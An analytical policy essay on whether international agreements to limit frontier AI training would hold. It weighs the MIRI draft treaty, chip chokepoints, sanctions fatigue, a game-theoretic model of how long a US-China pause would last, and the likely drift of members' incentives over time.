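Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a full draft treaty. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, needed. Every cluster of more than 16 leading chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that decides by consensus.

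Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, so access to chips would be a reward for joining. If a member broke the rules, the Council could demand closer monitoring, make it give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against members and non-members alike. Before leaving, a country would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

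Under the consensus rule, the United States or China could block a joint call for sanctions against itself. The other could still impose its own trade restrictions or use force, but it would act without the coalition.

Other proposals use milder or more technical penalties. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines China and the NATO countries signing a cap on training. Violations might lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, but Finke expects great powers to face only minor material penalties and to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Countries that had not signed would face pressure to join. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that keep a violator's chips working, or restricting its trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a plan by Robert Trager and others to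 certify countries that regulate AI properly and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists withdrawing security guarantees and shared AI benefits as other possible punishments.

Researchers have paid much more attention to how members of an AI agreement would catch a violator than to whether they would keep punishing one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies the technical methods for detection, explicitly leaves out commercial frictions and disputes over sovereignty, the pressures that weakened the coalitions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

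### Reasons to expect faster fatigue

A refiner that refuses Iranian oil gives up roughly the same discount each year, but what a government gives up by limiting AI may grow. Four American technology companies were on course to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI data centres. That was 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

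However, spending shows only what companies hope to earn. The MIRI draft would let them keep selling their existing models, so members would give up only further improvements. While chips are scarce, a chipmaker that refuses one customer can also sell to another at little loss. This helps a coalition that denies chips to one country, but it helps less if the coalition's members are limiting their own training too.

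The companies that have paid for data centres will want to use them. A MIRI researcher, speaking in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guessed that the AI industry is about one and a half orders of magnitude (roughly thirty times) larger than the industries in comparable treaties. Finke expects companies to work hard at meeting the formal conditions for lifting a limit, whether or not the danger has passed. But some might come to like the limit, because a company with a leading model and plenty of data centres could keep earning from both while the law stopped newcomers from overtaking it.

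AI also has military uses. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI "both for economic and warfighting reasons". It also expects China to cheat on any agreement while the United States obeys. This argument is serious, and AI's military value could make members less willing to limit themselves. But it could also make them more willing to deny chips to outsiders, since even against Iraq, enforcement held best where the military stakes were highest.

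More efficient training is a harder problem because it makes the same enforcement less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 1,100 in two years, 120 in four and 40 in five. They think it is fairly easy to find a data centre with 10,000 chips and perhaps very hard to find one with fewer than 100. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that preventing a particular capability indefinitely is probably not viable.

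The MIRI draft tries to slow this trend by banning research into better algorithms, but such a ban is much harder to check than the number of chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues instead that better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power, so the leaders should stay ahead and could use their AI to defend against weaker systems. That is a reasonable answer if the agreement only manages the frontier as it moves, but it does not help an agreement meant to keep everyone below a fixed level.

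Finally, a limit on AI could withhold benefits from civilians, and a coalition that seems to be delaying cures would be hard to defend. The MIRI draft exempts specialised systems for uses such as diagnosis and drug discovery, which would solve most of this problem if it worked as written. Sanctions on Iran also exempted medicine, and their record suggests that an exemption might not be enough in practice. A cloud company that earns little from a hospital may refuse its business to avoid the cost of checking the hospital.

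### Reasons to expect slower fatigue

Denying a country advanced chips requires cooperation from far fewer governments than stopping Iran's oil trade did. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes most AI chips on one type of production line, which probably only two or three plants have. The House Select Committee on China concludes that the United States and its allies still control the key chokepoints but have not fully used them.

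Voluntary agreements tend to stay small. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews models in which an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In these models, typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives. An agreement that small could not stop climate change, but it could control the supply of advanced chips if the right countries joined.

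On the other hand, the target can direct all its offers and threats at one supplier, and it has a strong incentive to build its own industry. China already makes some notable AI chips. The small number of suppliers may help the coalition only until China no longer needs them.

Rivals might also keep to an agreement because each fears what the other would do if it collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which countries would prefer not to build it if they had even a little trust that others would hold back too. In that case an agreement would need hardly any enforcement. But this holds only if governments think superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, because a government that expected to control it would still be tempted to cheat.

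*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that temptation with two countries that agree to pause their AI development. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not find out in time. If the other does find out in time, it restarts its programme and both end up with 1. Cheating therefore has the higher expected payoff unless the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

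Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up. The other side then has less time to discover it, and needs more intensive monitoring to have the same 32% chance of doing so. Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 minus 1), which limits how much monitoring it will do. With Gan's assumed costs, the limit is 0.0556 expected findings a month.

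| Months into the pause | Time for the trailing country to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed (expected findings per month) | Worth paying for? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | No |

Cooperation lasts 18.9 months in this example. It lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if monitoring costs twice as much. Cooperation lasts 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it.

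So fear that the other side will defect helps only if there is time to respond. A country six months behind but with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and at Gan's basic monitoring cost no agreement could start. The payoffs are invented, so these times are not forecasts. But the model shows that a coalition can fail without fatigue or a change of alliance, because monitoring the other country comes to cost more than the agreement is worth.

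A supplier can also take back some of the AI it provides, which it can't do with oil it has sold. A customer who rents chips over the internet, for example, can lose access overnight. This makes penalties quick. It also makes access to AI better than a grant as compensation for a neighbour that closes its border, because the neighbour would keep the grant after reopening the border.

However, this works only for rented services and for chips that someone can switch off remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is courting other countries with open-source AI. A government that fears losing American services could turn to those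 models.

Visible accidents might renew members' concern, as North Korea's missile tests did for China in 2017. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026 after weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But an agreement that works well should reduce accidents, leaving members with fewer reminders of why it exists. Governments might also respond to an accident in a rival's laboratory by speeding up their own work.

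### Who is enforcing against whom

If the United States and China jointly enforced a limit against a smaller state, the closest precedent would be the campaign against North Korea up to 2017. Suppliers would lose only one modest market, and the target would have no great power to turn to, so fatigue should set in slowly. Most of the leaks would probably come from trading states such as Singapore and Malaysia. The main danger is that one of the great powers comes to need the target, as Russia came to need North Korean shells.

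An agreement of this kind might start with the two powers restraining each other. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published such a scenario, called Plan A, in July 2026, aimed at delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two countries count each other's chips, inspect data centres and later pause development for five years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan covers about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, although much of the verification work has not started or is behind schedule. He also thinks it treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are central to the problem. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan mostly makes everyone's AI work visible and leaves the rules to whoever has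 more bargaining power. If so, smaller members would join under pressure and have little reason to keep enforcing the agreement once that pressure eased.

The Chinese-American talks of autumn 2026 are weak evidence that the two powers would enforce anything together. Roytburg reported that they held a first discussion in September while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At a summit in Washington on 25 September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese government's statement still called the subject AI. America's trade representative said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments"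 (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

On 19 November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They announced no limits on training or chips. The new American rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect the same day.

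None of this obliges either country to restrain its own companies or to deny anything to a third state. Scher and colleagues describe possible stages leading to their treaty, with secure communication channels in the second and negotiated limits in the third. The talks had reached only part of the second stage, and a hotline is also useful to rivals who intend to keep racing. Most encouragingly, the two governments kept talking while the United States was tightening its chip controls. They would need to keep talking through such disputes in any joint campaign, as they did over North Korea.

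A bloc that tried to enforce a limit against a permanent member of the UN Security Council would be in a much weaker position. The target could veto any resolution there, so members would be bound only if they made a separate treaty. The target would also be one of their largest customers, and it could retaliate, as China did by restricting exports of rare-earth magnets. Fear of the target might keep the coalition together for a long time, but each new restriction would be expensive for its members.

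The worst case is a coalition whose lead state breaks the agreement. When the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, the other parties had no way to punish it, and their companies obeyed American sanctions. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in principle cut American companies off from new chips. But all four rely on the United States for protection, and the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years.

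Rivals might then turn to force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff in which great powers deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A country can make this threat alone, so enforcement wouldn't depend on keeping a coalition together. But the threat could also start a war, especially if a government mistakes an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project.

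### Where the answer flips

Under the participation condition, a government stays in a coalition as long as its reasons for staying are worth at least as much as the trade it gives up. For AI, this loss should also include the value a member gives up by restraining its own companies.

The table shows the first yearly review at which an invented country that makes chipmaking machines would leave the agreement. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year. Breaking its commitment would cost the country 2, and the expected penalty is 1. By complying, it forgoes 8 at the start, and this amount grows every year. Its security benefit depends on how dangerous it thinks uncontrolled AI is.

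| Growth of forgone value | Low perceived danger (benefit 7) | Medium (benefit 13) | High (benefit 29) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% a year | Year 3 | Year 8 | Year 15 |
| 25% a year | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 7 |
| 50% a year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 |

If the commercial value a government gives up by staying in an AI agreement keeps compounding, it will eventually exceed any fixed benefit of staying. For example, if the benefit starts at four times the forgone value, and the forgone value grows by half each year, the government will leave within four years.

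But perceived danger may grow too, since more capable AI is both more valuable and more dangerous. In the medium case with 25% growth, the country leaves in year 4 if its security benefit stays at 13. If the benefit grows by 10% a year, the country leaves in year 5, and at 20% it stays until year 13. If the benefit also grows by 25%, the country never leaves. The growth of commercial value relative to perceived danger therefore matters more than how worried the government was when it joined.

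An accident would delay a country's departure only briefly. Suppose an accident in year 4 of the medium case doubles the security benefit to 26, and half of the increase fades each year. The country stays that year and leaves the next.

A lead state that violates the agreement is hard to resist because other countries then expect a penalty for enforcing it. If the lead state threatens a penalty of 8, the medium country has reasons worth 15 to enforce (13 plus 2) but would lose 16 by doing so (8 in forgone trade plus the penalty), so it gives up in the first year.

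This assumes the government is a single decision-maker that correctly perceives its own interests. In practice, companies would notice the lost profits immediately, while the danger would still be disputed, so governments might well leave sooner than the table suggests.

### Which remedies would carry over

Compensation looks more promising for AI than it was for Iraq's neighbours, provided it grows with the loss. In the medium case with 25% growth, a fixed payment of 3.2 a year (40% of the first year's loss) does not delay the country's departure from year 4. A payment of 40% of each year's loss delays it until year 6.

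Shared access to AI could work like such a payment, because a government would lose that access if it left the coalition, and the access becomes more valuable as AI improves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests that sharing AI resources could attract countries that are not at the frontier. America's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule included a version of this idea. Companies in countries with capped chip imports could have bought more chips if they cut supply ties with China and met strict standards, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also discussed using chips as leverage in deals with countries that might side with either America or China.

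Rewarding enforcement with chips creates two problems. A country could collect the chips and then leave. Scher and colleagues therefore propose approving most chip sales between members but examining each sale of chipmaking machines. The lead state could also keep supplying a friendly government that had stopped enforcing the rules, as the United States kept giving aid to Jordan. The temptation would be stronger with chips, because the lead state's companies would earn money from every shipment.

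Secondary sanctions should also work well for enforcing AI agreements, since most large technology companies need the American market. The threat of sanctions would do little to deter a Chinese chipmaker that buys and sells mostly at home, just as it did little to deter the small refineries in Shandong.

An automatic penalty could go further than snapback if it were built into the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. The penalty would then take effect without help from customs officers or banks. Secure versions of these chips might take two to five years to develop. They would also let any licensing country damage the others' economies during an unrelated quarrel. Governments would have good reason to worry about that, because the dispute over the Iran committee left every other sanctions committee without a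 chair.

The lesson of the North Korea panel is that no single member should be able to end monitoring. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification and receive everything the agreement's technical staff collect, so neither could use a veto to cut off the other's information. But a challenge inspection would need both countries' consent, so either could block an inspection of itself or a friendly country.

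Members would also need to agree on how the limits end, which the Council never managed over Iraq. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The MIRI draft has no end date and leaves the conditions for lifting it open to debate. Finke prefers a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide when development could safely resume. A fixed period would give companies a date to lobby towards, and Finke admits that they might spend the last months preparing to expand, but members would at least have a review date they had all accepted.
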